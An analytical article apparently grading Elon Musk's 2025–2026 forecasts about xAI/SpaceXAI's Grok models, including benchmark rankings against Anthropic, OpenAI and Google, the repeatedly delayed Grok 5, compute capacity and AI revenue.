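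The first half of the forecast is *missed*. When Musk made it, xAI was behind OpenAI on the index. Its models briefly led both Gemini and ChatGPT on some tests in late 2025, but that isn't "far beyond". On 17 April 2026, Musk posted that xAI had "a lot of catching up to do", as quoted in Basenor's *Elon Musk Admits xAI Has 'A Lot of Catching Up to Do'* (2026), a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories. In August 2026, a year after the forecast, Grok 4.6 was only level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

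The half about Google turned out better for Musk. On 9 July 2026 only Anthropic's models ranked above Grok 4.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, so xAI had passed everything Google had released, ten and a half months after Musk's forecast. That is a long time to call "soon" in a field where xAI had twice lost first place within about five weeks. "Significantly" is also in doubt, because a ranking doesn't show the margin. This half is *partly met*.

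xAI passed Google, which Musk had expected to be the harder step. It didn't leave everyone else far behind, though he had treated that as almost a formality.

Musk set no date for the challenge from China, so that remark can't really be called wrong yet. But MUFG's list of the arena's top five models as of 23 July 2026 includes no Chinese model. Anthropic has the first four places, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 is fifth. Google and Grok are also absent, although Grok 4.5 had been out for only two weeks and may not have received enough votes.

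### The dismissal of Anthropic

On 23 September 2025, a month after the forecast about Google, Musk wrote that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". ChinaTechNews's *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026), a repost of the Washington Examiner's article, links to Musk's post. The date comes from the timestamp in the post's ID number.

This is a negative rank forecast, and it is about as strong as a forecast can be. In probability theory, the possible outcomes include everything that might happen, however unlikely, so leaving one off the list gives it a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the earlier probability by a factor that depends on how well the evidence fits, so zero stays zero. As Anthropic improved, someone who had started at 2% could have moved to 10% and then 40%, while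 someone who really meant zero would have had to throw out the calculation and start again.

Musk presumably didn't mean "no chance" literally, since people say it when they mean "very unlikely". In September 2025 there was a fair case for calling it unlikely. The arena's top five that July included two models from Google, two from OpenAI and Grok 4, but nothing from Anthropic, whose Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been third a year earlier. Someone who saw only those two tables might well have thought that Anthropic was fading.

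But other evidence at the time was enough to keep Anthropic on the list of possible winners, even though it didn't show that the company would lead. Claude Opus 4 ranked second to Grok 4 among commercial models on ARC-AGI-2 and tied with it on MMLU-Pro, and programmers unhappy with Grok 4's code were citing Claude as one of the better alternatives.

If Musk ruled Anthropic out because it had less compute, he also overlooked that a lab can rent compute it doesn't own. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had agreed to supply Anthropic with chips. By May 2026 Anthropic was also renting a data centre from Musk's own company, SpaceX.

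Musk kept up the attacks. In February 2026, when Anthropic announced a valuation of $380 billion, he called the company "misanthropic", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, reports that he also accused it of hating Western civilisation. These complaints were more about Anthropic's character than its prospects, but they don't suggest that he was reconsidering. By May, investors were expected to value the company at about $900 billion.

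### Forecasting the other runners

A forecast that xAI will lead is also a forecast about its rivals, because xAI leads only if its best model beats every rival's. Musk therefore had to be right about the strongest rival without knowing in advance which one that would be.

Suppose, for illustration, that xAI has four serious rivals, and each has a 20% chance of making a leap within a year that xAI can't match. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one rival does so is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. A forecaster who considers only Google would put the risk at 20%, and he could be wrong about who will lead even if he is right about Google and his own company.

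Real labs aren't independent, because they hire each other's staff, copy each other's methods and often buy the same chips. Their leaps therefore tend to come at the same time, so the true figure would be somewhat lower than 59%, though still well above 20%.

On 9 July 2026, Anthropic was the only company ahead of SpaceXAI on the Artificial Analysis index. Without Anthropic, which Musk had left out of the field in September 2025, SpaceXAI would have ranked first that day. It might not have stayed first for long, because OpenAI released a new model to the public on the same day.

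Musk was also too optimistic about his own company. Grok 5, its next big model, had not come out by July 2026, and xAI still needed to catch up in April, although he had predicted it would go "far beyond" OpenAI. But xAI did keep improving at a pace few labs matched, and Musk's larger mistake seems to have been misjudging which other labs were serious competitors.

### "I was clearly wrong"

Musk took back the dismissal on 9 July 2026, nine and a half months after making it. An X user had pointed out that Anthropic relied on SpaceX's computers and that Musk could "kill" it. Musk replied that he had been "clearly wrong about Anthropic", that it was obviously the current leader in AI, and that no other company had released a model as good as Mythos or Fable. The Washington Examiner reported that Anthropic had released both models in June, then temporarily withdrawn them worldwide because of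 American export controls.

Musk's dismissal of Anthropic is rated *missed*. He wrote in September that Anthropic could not possibly win, but it was the leader in July, and a company in first place has some chance of winning even if it may still lose. Musk evidently agreed that the dismissal was wrong.

There are reasons to be a little cynical about the timing. Anthropic had become a very large customer of SpaceX, and SpaceX had just sold shares to the public, so its new shareholders had an interest in hearing that Anthropic was doing well. Musk had been warming to Anthropic since May, when he met its senior staff and wrote that no one had set off his "evil detector". eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* (2026) described the change of tone as steady but called the July post a rare public U-turn.

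The admission went against Musk's commercial interest, however. SpaceXAI had launched Grok 4.5 the day before, and chief executives don't usually tell customers during launch week that another company's model is better. Musk could have promised not to cut Anthropic off without saying who was ahead. He also didn't reinterpret his original post as a weaker claim or complain about the benchmarks. He deserves credit for correcting himself so plainly, which many forecasters never do.

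The correction was also consistent with how Musk described his own product. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he calls Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model" that was faster and cheaper, comparing it with Anthropic's Opus line rather than with Mythos or Fable. The index also ranked Anthropic first, so Musk's public account of the rankings was about right for at least a couple of days.

Musk withdrew only the remark about Anthropic, not his August 2025 forecast about going far beyond everyone but Google. His more modest tone didn't last either, and five weeks later he was calling Grok 4.6 "Objectively #1", as Terzo reported.

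In the July post, Musk also forecast that Anthropic would "undoubtedly have Mythos 2 ready soon", so he expected the leader to keep improving. He did not allow for such improvement in the condition he attached to his own forecast eleven weeks later.

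## The moving release date of Grok 5

Musk expected Grok 5 to put his company clearly ahead of its rivals, so much of what he forecast in 2025 depended on when it came out. He has given four release dates since August 2025, two of which have passed. SpaceXAI had not released the model by 6 December 2026, and several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta testing, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

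### Four dates

| Day of the statement | Promised date | Claim attached | Outcome on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between August and November 2025 | By the end of 2025 | "Crushingly good", with a real shot at artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) | Missed, by 340 days so far |
| 14 November 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | The smartest AI in the world by a significant margin | Missed, by 250 days so far |
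| 4 August 2026 | Before the end of 2026 | SpaceX's data would make Grok "by far the best engineer" | Still open, with 25 days left |
| 10 November 2026 | Perhaps two or three months later, so by about 10 February 2027 | Should beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Still open, with 66 days left |

The wording of the first promise comes from Reed's article *Musk announces Grok 5, aims for AGI breakthrough by end of 2025*, which mentions GPT-5 and so can't be older than August 2025. The article appeared on a minor site, but WeShop AI, a software seller whose blog cites MarketWatch, also describes a delay from the end of 2025 to early 2026.

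Musk announced that delay at the annual investment conference of Baron Capital, an American fund manager. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* quotes the claim about a significant margin, and 新智元 adds that Musk expected Grok 5 to lead on every metric. He had said much the same about Grok 3, which lost on one test in xAI's own launch table.

Musk seems to have gone four months after the first quarter without naming a new date. *Grok 5 Release Date* (Marine, 2026) reported in May that the company had said only that the model was in training. Musk gave the next date on SpaceX's August earnings call, saying Grok 5 "should be out before the end of this year" (SpaceX, 2026). He was more careful about this date than about one of the company's revenue targets, which he told the same analysts was "not a question mark".

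Musk's statement on 10 November was less formal. A user asked whether Grok 4.8 could beat Opus 5.5. Musk said no, called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, and added that Grok 5 should beat it, perhaps in two or three months. That isn't strictly a release date, but in practice only a release could confirm the forecast. Even two months would run into January 2027, so Musk may already have given up on a 2026 release without saying so.

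The slips in the table are minimums because they will grow until Grok 5 comes out. A release on 31 December would be 365 days after the first promised date and 275 days after the second. A release on 10 February would be 406 and 316 days after those dates, and 41 days after the date given on the earnings call.

Musk's expected release of Grok 5 has stayed a few months away. In November 2025 his latest date for it was 137 days off. It was 149 days off in August 2026 and 92 days off in November 2026. The release had come only 45 days closer in nearly a year, so the date had moved back about seven days for every eight that passed. At that rate, the last 92 days would take two years. That is surely too pessimistic, since training runs do end, but the dates would have been little help to anyone planning around them.

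Musk's release forecasts have been much more accurate for models that were almost ready. On the August call he said Grok 4.6 would come out "probably next week", and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) is dated eight days later. In February 2025 he said Grok 3 was weeks away, and xAI unveiled it four days later. Finished models are easier to predict because they need only final checks and a launch, while training can run into trouble at many points. Grok 5 was still in training when Musk gave the first-quarter date, and it was still in training in March 2026, according to Basenor's *Is xAI Really 7 Months Behind?*.

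### Six trillion parameters, or ten

Musk told the Baron conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4. Parameters are the numbers a model learns during training. On 8 April 2026 he said that Colossus II, the company's newer data centre, was training seven models, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. 新智元 notes that he didn't say which would become Grok 5, and that the company still hasn't announced the model's final size.

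Grok 5's parameter count is a poor guide to how good the model will be. Musk said Grok 4.5 used a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). That is half the size he had implied for Grok 4, yet he called the newer model a huge improvement, and in July only Anthropic's models ranked above it on the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, has only 750 billion parameters, but it runs some of its layers repeatedly and reportedly performs like a model three or four times as big. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for any one word, and SpaceXAI hasn't published how many Grok 5 uses.

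### A 10% chance of AGI

At the same conference, Musk put the chance that Grok 5 would achieve AGI at about 10%. This is one of his few forecasts about Grok that include a probability.

A single result will still be weak evidence of whether 10% was right. The Brier score, a standard measure of such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If Grok 5 turns out not to be AGI, Musk will score an excellent 0.01, but almost any sceptic would also score well, and one who had said 1% would score 0.0001. The result would favour that sceptic over Musk by only 1.1 to 1, because the sceptic gave it a 99% chance and Musk gave it 90%. If Grok 5 does turn out to be AGI, Musk will score a poor 0.81, but the result would favour him over the sceptic by 10 to 1. Testing whether events he gives a 10% chance happen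 about 10% of the time would take dozens of similar forecasts, which he hasn't made.

He also seems to have become more confident. On 14 September 2026 a user asked how close Grok 4.8 would be to AGI, and Musk replied that it would be Grok 5, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Taken literally, his reply expresses near certainty. If Musk now means 90% and Grok 5 falls short, his score will be 0.81. A one-line reply on X probably deserves less weight than an estimate he gave to investors, but the two are far apart.

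Deciding whether Grok 5 is AGI requires a definition that doesn't change after the launch. Musk came close to giving one on the August call, when he said it wasn't clear to him that there would be anything digital AI couldn't do by the end of 2027. By that standard, Grok 5 would be AGI if it could do any work that a skilled person can do at a computer. Outside testers could compare it with people on a wide range of such jobs, and it would fail if there were one important kind of work it clearly couldn't do. Showing that it passed would be harder, since no list of jobs is complete, and an announcement from Musk on launch day shouldn't count as proof.

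It is also somewhat unclear which model the 10% applies to. Musk gave the estimate for a 6-trillion-parameter model that he expected within months. SpaceXAI may release a bigger one, trained partly on data that wasn't in the original plan.

### Why it is late

The model's size is the most obvious explanation for the delay if the plan grew after Musk set the date, which the 10-trillion model suggests is possible, or if he badly underestimated how long training would take. Otherwise size doesn't explain it, because he announced the 6 trillion parameters and the first-quarter date in the same talk, so he knew the size when he chose the date. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token of training data. A model twice as big as Grok 4 would need twice the computation with the same data, and four times as much if the data doubled too. Going from 6 trillion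 parameters to 10 trillion would multiply the requirement again, by between 1.7 and 2.8, depending on how much the data grew.

A shortage of hardware is a weaker explanation. According to CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models, a SpaceX filing links Grok 5 to Colossus II, where the next expansion should add at least 220,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. If Grok 5 had to wait for those chips, that would explain some of the delay. But 新智元 reports that Colossus II was also serving Anthropic under an agreement covering about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. When an analyst asked how SpaceX would divide its growing capacity, Musk said he expected maybe 10% of it to go to training Grok. A company short of chips for its flagship model doesn't usually rent out so many. Either SpaceX preferred the rental income to an earlier release, or something else was delaying Grok 5 and more chips wouldn't have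 helped much.

A software rewrite may have delayed Grok 5. In December 2026 Musk said that a team had spent six to eight months rewriting the company's software for training and running models from scratch in C and C++. Some of the team had previously written software for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, and Starship, its largest rocket. The company was also rebuilding its AI staff during this period, which may have slowed the work. Musk had said in September that Grok 4.8 was about to finish training on the new software, so the training part must have worked by the summer. If it took six to eight months to get that far, the project began around the turn of the year. The rewrite could therefore explain why Grok 5 missed the first quarter and remained late, but it explains little of the delay at the end of 2025.

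The most generous explanation for the missed dates is that the company changed its plan and released its improvements in smaller steps. In June 2026 Musk said it would release a new model, trained from scratch, every month for the rest of the year. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 followed that summer, so the delay to Grok 5 mattered less to customers, but the forecasts were still wrong. While he was promising Grok 5, Musk didn't call any of these smaller releases the smartest model in the world by a significant margin, and each took computing time and staff that could have gone into the bigger model. The monthly schedule has also fallen behind, since Grok 4.8 was still in beta almost three months after Musk said its training was about to end.

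SpaceXAI could also meet the December date by calling its next good model Grok 5, whatever its size, although a model with 2 trillion parameters would be hard to call the one Musk described to investors in 2025. The company has changed its numbering plans before, when it skipped Grok 3.5. Musk's September posts put a Grok 4.9 between Grok 4.8 and Grok 5, so keeping to that order would mean finishing one beta and launching two more models before the end of the year.

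The software rewrite seems the best explanation for the delay in 2026, along with release dates that were too optimistic from the start. Grok 5 had missed its first release date before most of the other explanations could apply.

### Newer rivals

When Musk spoke at the Baron conference, Grok 5's likely rivals were models such as Google's Gemini 3, which came out that month, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5, which he later described as a shock to the system. A year later he was comparing Grok 5 with Opus 5.5. By early December people were sharing demos online that they believed came from a newer model, Opus 5.6, although nobody had officially confirmed it.

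The delay could erase Grok 5's lead even if the model turned out as well as expected. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in November 2025 xAI had good reason to expect Grok 5 to be 10 points ahead of its best rival at the end of March, and that the best rival then improved by 1.5 points a month. The lead would be gone in less than seven months. After 250 days the rival would have gained about 12 points, and the same Grok 5 would come out about 2 points behind.

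SpaceXAI could avoid this by improving Grok 5 during the delay. On the August call Musk said the company would train it on all the data SpaceX had produced in almost 25 years, which no rival has. The new software may help too. But these improvements would have to be worth those 12 points just to preserve the original lead. Some choices, such as the number of parameters, are also hard to change once a big run has started, so a model that takes a long time to train can come out with a year-old design. On the same call Musk said that an AI from two years earlier felt like something that belonged in a museum, and Grok 5 is already almost a year late.

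Musk's claims for Grok 5 have become more modest as its release date has moved. In 2025 he said it would lead on every metric by a significant margin. In September 2026 he thought it might surpass every model then available, and in November he said it should beat Opus 5.5. If Grok 5 comes out in February and beats Opus 5.5, his November forecast will have been right, but Grok 5 could still be behind Anthropic's newest model by then.

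## The March 2026 promise to catch up within the year

In March 2026, as Grok 5 was about to miss its second release date, the forecaster Peter Wildeford ranked the main AI developers using benchmarks and press reports. He put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a virtual tie for first, with xAI and Meta about seven months behind, the leading Chinese labs nine months behind, and France's Mistral about a year and a half behind. Musk replied on 14 March that xAI would "catch up this year" and that by 2029 it would be so far ahead that people would need the James Webb Space Telescope to see who was second. Teslarati (2026), a news site that follows Musk's companies, reported the exchange.

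In August 2025, Musk had expected xAI to be far beyond every company but Google. In March 2026, he promised only that it would catch up, conceding that it was behind.

### What a seven-month lag means

Analysts have to convert benchmark scores into months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes two kinds of gap. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leaders first reached the laggard's present level. The forward-looking gap is the time the laggard will need to reach the leaders' present level. People usually quote the backward-looking gap because the forward-looking one depends on guesses about compute, talent and how much AI will speed up research. If Wildeford meant the backward-looking gap, xAI's best model in March 2026 was about as good as the best one available in mid-August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out.

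An analyst can convert a gap in scores into a lag in months by using the rate at which the best score has been rising. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs a composite measure called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its top score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, a seven-month lag equals a gap of about 8 points.

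Converting scores into months is rough because the record score rises in jumps, when labs release new models. OpenAI's o1 set a record of 142.7 on Epoch's index in December 2024, and the next record was 144.6, set by Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025. A model that scored 142.5 would therefore be matched to the frontier of December and one that scored 143 to that of March, so half a point changes the estimated lag by three and a half months. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro was also nearly five points wide, which is about four months of progress. Wildeford's estimate of seven months was partly a judgement, since he used reporting as well as scores, and five or nine months would probably have been defensible too.

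Musk's deadline was 292 days away. To close a seven-month gap by then, xAI had to improve about 1.7 times as fast as its rivals, since it had to match their progress for the rest of the year and also make up the seven months it was behind. That was demanding but not absurd for a company that had taken first place twice in 2025.

The 2029 half of the forecast has no clear threshold. Even a seven-month lead, a very modest reading of the remark about the telescope, would require xAI to improve about 1.4 times as fast as its best rival for three years. It is too early to judge this half.

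### Rebuilding the company

Two of xAI's co-founders left the week Musk made the promise and two more had left in February, bringing the total to nine of the 11 people who founded the company with him, according to Fortune (2026). Musk wrote that xAI was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up. He said Tesla, his car company, had gone through a similar process.

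The immediate problem was coding. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East linked the rebuilding to xAI's failure to make a tool that could compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported in April that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were better, and that some xAI staff were using Claude to write code. The sources were anonymous, but the report is believable because Musk had admitted much the same thing. It is also more damaging than a poor benchmark score, since these people had good reason to use their own company's product.

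The forecast could still come true despite the turmoil. Musk had said xAI was badly built, so he was at least likely to change it, and he had the money to buy what it lacked. The "gamble" in Bloomberg's headline was the deal for Cursor, whose data would soon help train Grok. But losing most of the founding team usually slows a company for a while, and Musk had given himself less than ten months.

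By late May he was more guarded. He told Peter Diamandis that his AI would be "great" and that he would never give up trying to make it the best, according to IBTimes UK, but he didn't forecast that it would be the best. His request that critics wait three years is consistent with the part of the March forecast about 2029, but he didn't repeat the promise about 2026. He also pointed out that SpaceX had achieved nothing of note after three years, and that people wrote it off as dead after six, when three launches in a row had failed. SpaceX's history shows that Musk can recover from a bad start, but an AI lab can't withstand several slow years as a rocket company could, because AI labs replace their best models every few months.

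### A new model every month

A month later, on 28 June, Musk went further, writing that the company would release models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year. IANS reported the promise and said Grok 4.5 had entered private testing at SpaceX and Tesla. Training from scratch means creating a new base model, which takes much longer than improving an old one. A company can do it monthly only if it has several training runs going at once.

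SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September. It released no successor in October or November.

Three substantial releases in eleven weeks was fast, but only two of the models were new from the ground up. Grok 4.5 used a new base model, V9, although V9 had finished its main training in late May, before Musk made the promise. Grok 4.7 used another, larger base model. Grok 4.6 came mostly from training the existing model for longer, according to SiliconANGLE. SpaceXAI therefore kept Musk's promise in two of the first five months, and the forecast is *missed*. It would be missed even if any new Grok model counted, because none came out in October or November.

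### Grok 4.5

Grok 4.5 came out about three weeks after the mid-June date suggested in earlier updates. Musk called it "Opus-class", and SpaceXAI published a chart in which it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. The company didn't claim to have beaten its rivals' largest and newest models, though Axios reported that Musk expected to do so soon.

Independent tests supported most of this. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.5 a score of 54 on its Intelligence Index, 16 points more than Grok 4.3, released at the end of April. Grok 4.5 ranked fourth, behind Anthropic's Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and ahead of every Gemini model. That made SpaceXAI third among companies, but Artificial Analysis also called Grok 4.5 the "top non-Anthropic model", which would make SpaceXAI second. The phrase may refer to a narrower test, such as GDPval-AA, a set of professional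 tasks on which Grok 4.5 also came fourth. The detailed ranking is the safer guide, and it means that SpaceXAI would not have been first that day even without Anthropic.

Grok 4.5 did especially well at coding, the weakness that had led to the rebuilding. On a separate index of coding agents (programs that let a model write, run and correct code by itself), it scored 76, about level with GPT-5.5 and just below Fable 5. It cost about $2.50 per task, against $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5. Musk had bought some of this progress through Cursor, which helped train the model. Quartz reported that Cursor and Musk's company exchanged data and computing power.

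Grok 4.5 also did worse than Grok 4.3 in one respect, giving more wrong answers on a test of factual knowledge even though it gave more correct ones. Out of 100 questions, Grok 4.3 got about 35 right and 16 wrong, and declined to answer the other 49. Grok 4.5 got about 52 right and 26 wrong, and declined 22. The hallucination rate, which is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, rose from 25% to 54%. Artificial Analysis noted that an increase in both correct and wrong answers is common when models get larger.

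Grok 4.5 held its position only briefly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day. On 17 July Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the top version, was within one point of Fable 5, and that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was within three. Grok 4.5 was about six points behind Fable 5 on the scores given in August, so both models had apparently passed it within nine days. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller version, also cost less to run than Grok 4.5, at $0.21 per task on the index against $0.31.

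### Grok 4.6

*SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (Hall, 2026) reported SpaceXAI's claim that Grok 4.6 was about as intelligent as GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, and much cheaper. This time the claim about intelligence held up on Artificial Analysis's main index (2026), where Grok 4.6 tied with Sol on 61, one point behind Fable 5 and two behind Anthropic's Opus 5. Grok had gained 23 points in the three and a half months since Grok 4.3.

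Grok 4.6 did even better on agentic work, in which a model uses tools and takes many steps to finish a job. On 20 August it tied with Opus 5 for first place on Artificial Analysis's Agentic Index, with 59 points, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). In a private test of long office projects, it was behind the Opus 5 models but about level with Fable 5. It averaged about 53 steps per project, compared with about 103 for Opus 5.

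This was the closest SpaceXAI came to first place in 2026. Musk's "Objectively #1" was an exaggeration, but by less than usual.

### Grok 4.7

Musk told investors on 4 August that Grok 4.7 was three or four weeks away. It took nearly seven weeks, 20 days longer than the four-week estimate. Axios reported that he also predicted, around the time Grok 4.6 came out, that it would "exceed all current models".

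SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) made the milder claim that the model was "highly competitive in its class". The company published these scores in the announcement.

| Benchmark | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (software) | 40.4% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software) | 65.2% | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 53.0% | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
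| AA Briefcase v1.1 (office projects, as a rating) | 1,546 | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long computer tasks) | 20.3% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 15.8% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | 48.5% | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 improved on Grok 4.6 in every row and beat Sol in five of the seven. But it beat Fable 5.1 in only three, so by his own company's figures, Musk's forecast that it would exceed all current models counts as *missed*.

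SpaceXAI's choice of rivals also makes Grok look better. Sol had been on sale since July, and OpenAI had since released GPT-6 Astra, which tied with Fable 5.1 for the lead on the Artificial Analysis index in early September (Artificial Analysis, 2026). SpaceXAI left Astra out of its main table and compared it with Grok 4.7 on only three benchmarks. On one of them, GDPval, Fable 5.1 had a rating of 1,735, Grok 4.7 had 1,695 and Astra had 1,542. Grok 4.7 clearly beat Astra there, but even the older Grok 4.6 scored higher than Astra, so the test is weak evidence of who was ahead overall.

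Musk evidently didn't think Grok 4.7 had caught up either. Three days after its launch, he forecast that SpaceX would have a model in the class of Fable or GPT-6 in two to three months.

### How much of the gap closed

Grok's seven-month lag in March had shrunk considerably by August. Grok 4.6 scored one point below Fable 5, which Anthropic had first released in June. If that one-point difference doesn't matter, Grok was only about six to ten weeks behind on the backward-looking measure. Few labs have narrowed a gap this much in five months. Artificial Analysis wrote that the model brought SpaceXAI "back to the intelligence frontier". Axios also wrote that SpaceX and Meta had closed the gap, with a mix of performance and price that would have been hard to imagine from either company a year earlier.

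However, Axios also quoted John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, who "wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic". The timing of the releases supports him. Twice, SpaceXAI matched an OpenAI model shortly before OpenAI replaced it. Grok 4.5 came out a day before GPT-5.6, and Grok 4.6 drew level with GPT-5.6 Sol about four weeks before GPT-6 Astra appeared.

The index may have made Grok 4.6 look closer to the lead than it was, because some of its tests had become too easy to separate the top models. Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in line with the leading models. On the much harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 20.3% according to SpaceXAI's own table, while Sol, its equal on the August index, scored 37.3%. Grok 4.6 easily beat Sol on other harder tests, in electrical engineering and legal work, so the tie between them depended a lot on which tests the index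 included.

Artificial Analysis changed those tests soon afterwards. On 4 September it dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that the top models had nearly mastered, and gave more weight to private questions "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). After a bigger revision on 27 October, Grok 4.6 scores 31, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*. The new questions are harder for every model, so the fall from 61 doesn't mean that Grok 4.6 got worse. But GPT-6 Astra, which came out only four weeks after Grok 4.6, scores 57 on the same tests. On a set of 70 scientific research tasks, Astra completed 63% and Grok 4.6 completed 2.9%, or about two tasks.

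Those results make the August tie look less impressive. Grok 4.6 did much worse on several of the new private tests than you'd expect from its August ranking, and private tests are harder to train for than public ones. This doesn't prove that SpaceXAI trained the model to do well on public benchmarks, but the model is probably not as good as its August score implied.

### The price advantage

SpaceXAI charged the same prices for all three models, $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, even as the models improved. In mid-July, Opus 4.8 cost $25 per million output tokens, according to the financial data company PitchBook (2026). Sonali Basak, chief investment strategist at the investment platform iCapital, told Axios that a company doesn't need the best and most expensive model to succeed.

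But PitchBook also argued that the price per token is almost useless for predicting the cost of a task. An agent may repeat a cycle of planning, acting and checking dozens of times, reading a longer record of its work each time. The customer also pays for any retries, so a cheap model that needs three attempts can cost more than an expensive one that needs only one.

Grok 4.6 had the same token prices as Grok 4.5, but it cost $0.84 per task on the index, nearly three times as much as Grok 4.5. Its output tokens were 80% cheaper than Sol's, but it was only about 20% cheaper per task, since Sol had cost $1.04 per task in July. The two per-task costs come from different weeks, so the comparison is approximate.

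Rivals also cut their prices. SpaceXAI's September table lists Sol at $4 and $20, down from $5 and $30 in August. On the harder October index, Grok 4.6 costs $4.68 per task, while GPT-6 Astra costs $6.24 and scores 26 points more. One of OpenAI's autumn models scores nearly as high as Astra and costs $1.27 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Grok was cheaper than its rivals in July and August, but its price advantage was shrinking by the autumn, at least for difficult work.

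### A provisional verdict

"Catch up this year" could mean drawing level at some point in 2026 or being level when the year ends. The first reading is fair to Musk and probably more natural, since a runner who draws level has caught up even if she drops back later.

On that reading, the provisional verdict is *partly met*. SpaceXAI drew level with Anthropic on the Agentic Index in August. On the main index, the broadest measure available, it was level with OpenAI and ahead of Google but two points behind Anthropic, so it had caught two of the three companies Wildeford put at the top. The verdict can't get worse by 31 December because those results have already happened, but it could become *met on time* if SpaceXAI released a model that matched all three.

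If Musk meant the position at the end of the year, the forecast could still come true but looks unlikely to. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, with 55 to 58 points for the best three, and Google's Gemini 4 was next with 50. Google, which Grok had passed in July, was ahead again. SpaceXAI would need a big improvement before the end of December. In early December its newest full release was still Grok 4.7, which was behind Fable 5.1 on most tests in SpaceXAI's own table.

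## Forecasts about computing capacity and AI revenue

Musk has also forecast how much computing capacity SpaceX would build and how much revenue its AI business would earn. Rivals have much less control over those results than over Grok's ranking. These forecasts have turned out better than his forecasts about rank, which suggests that he is not simply a bad forecaster, although some of them were fairly easy to get right.

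### AI revenue against everything else

On 11 August 2026, Musk told a company-wide meeting that as soon as September, AI could bring in more revenue than all of SpaceX's other businesses combined. He also said it would "significantly exceed" the rest in the fourth quarter, according to eWEEK's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX AI Revenue Could Overtake Starlink* (2026). In the second quarter, AI revenue had been about $2.7 billion lower than the other businesses' revenue. Gerut (2026) reported the third-quarter results on 20 October in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.

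| Revenue, in billions of dollars | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| Connectivity (mostly Starlink) | 4.29 | 5.25 |
| Space | 0.96 | 1.77 |
| AI minus the other two | −2.69 | +0.54 |

SpaceX's AI business brought in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, compared with $7.02 billion for its other businesses combined. Musk's forecast was about September, but SpaceX doesn't publish monthly figures for each business. AI must have been ahead in at least one of the three months, most likely September because AI was growing fastest. If each business grew in a straight line from the middle of one quarter to the middle of the next, AI made about $3.1 billion in September and the rest made about $2.5 billion, and AI had already overtaken them in August. The forecast would be wrong only if AI had earned an unusually large share of its revenue early in the quarter, which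 is hard to believe because new contracts were still growing and Cursor didn't join until mid-August. The verdict is *met on time*.

The result depends somewhat on what counts as AI. The segment, which SpaceX now calls Super Intelligence, includes X, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reported that $538 million of the segment's revenue came from advertising. If advertising is excluded, AI's lead for the quarter shrinks to $7 million. If it is counted with the other businesses, AI was about $530 million behind. Even then, AI would probably have been slightly ahead in September alone, which would leave the verdict unchanged.

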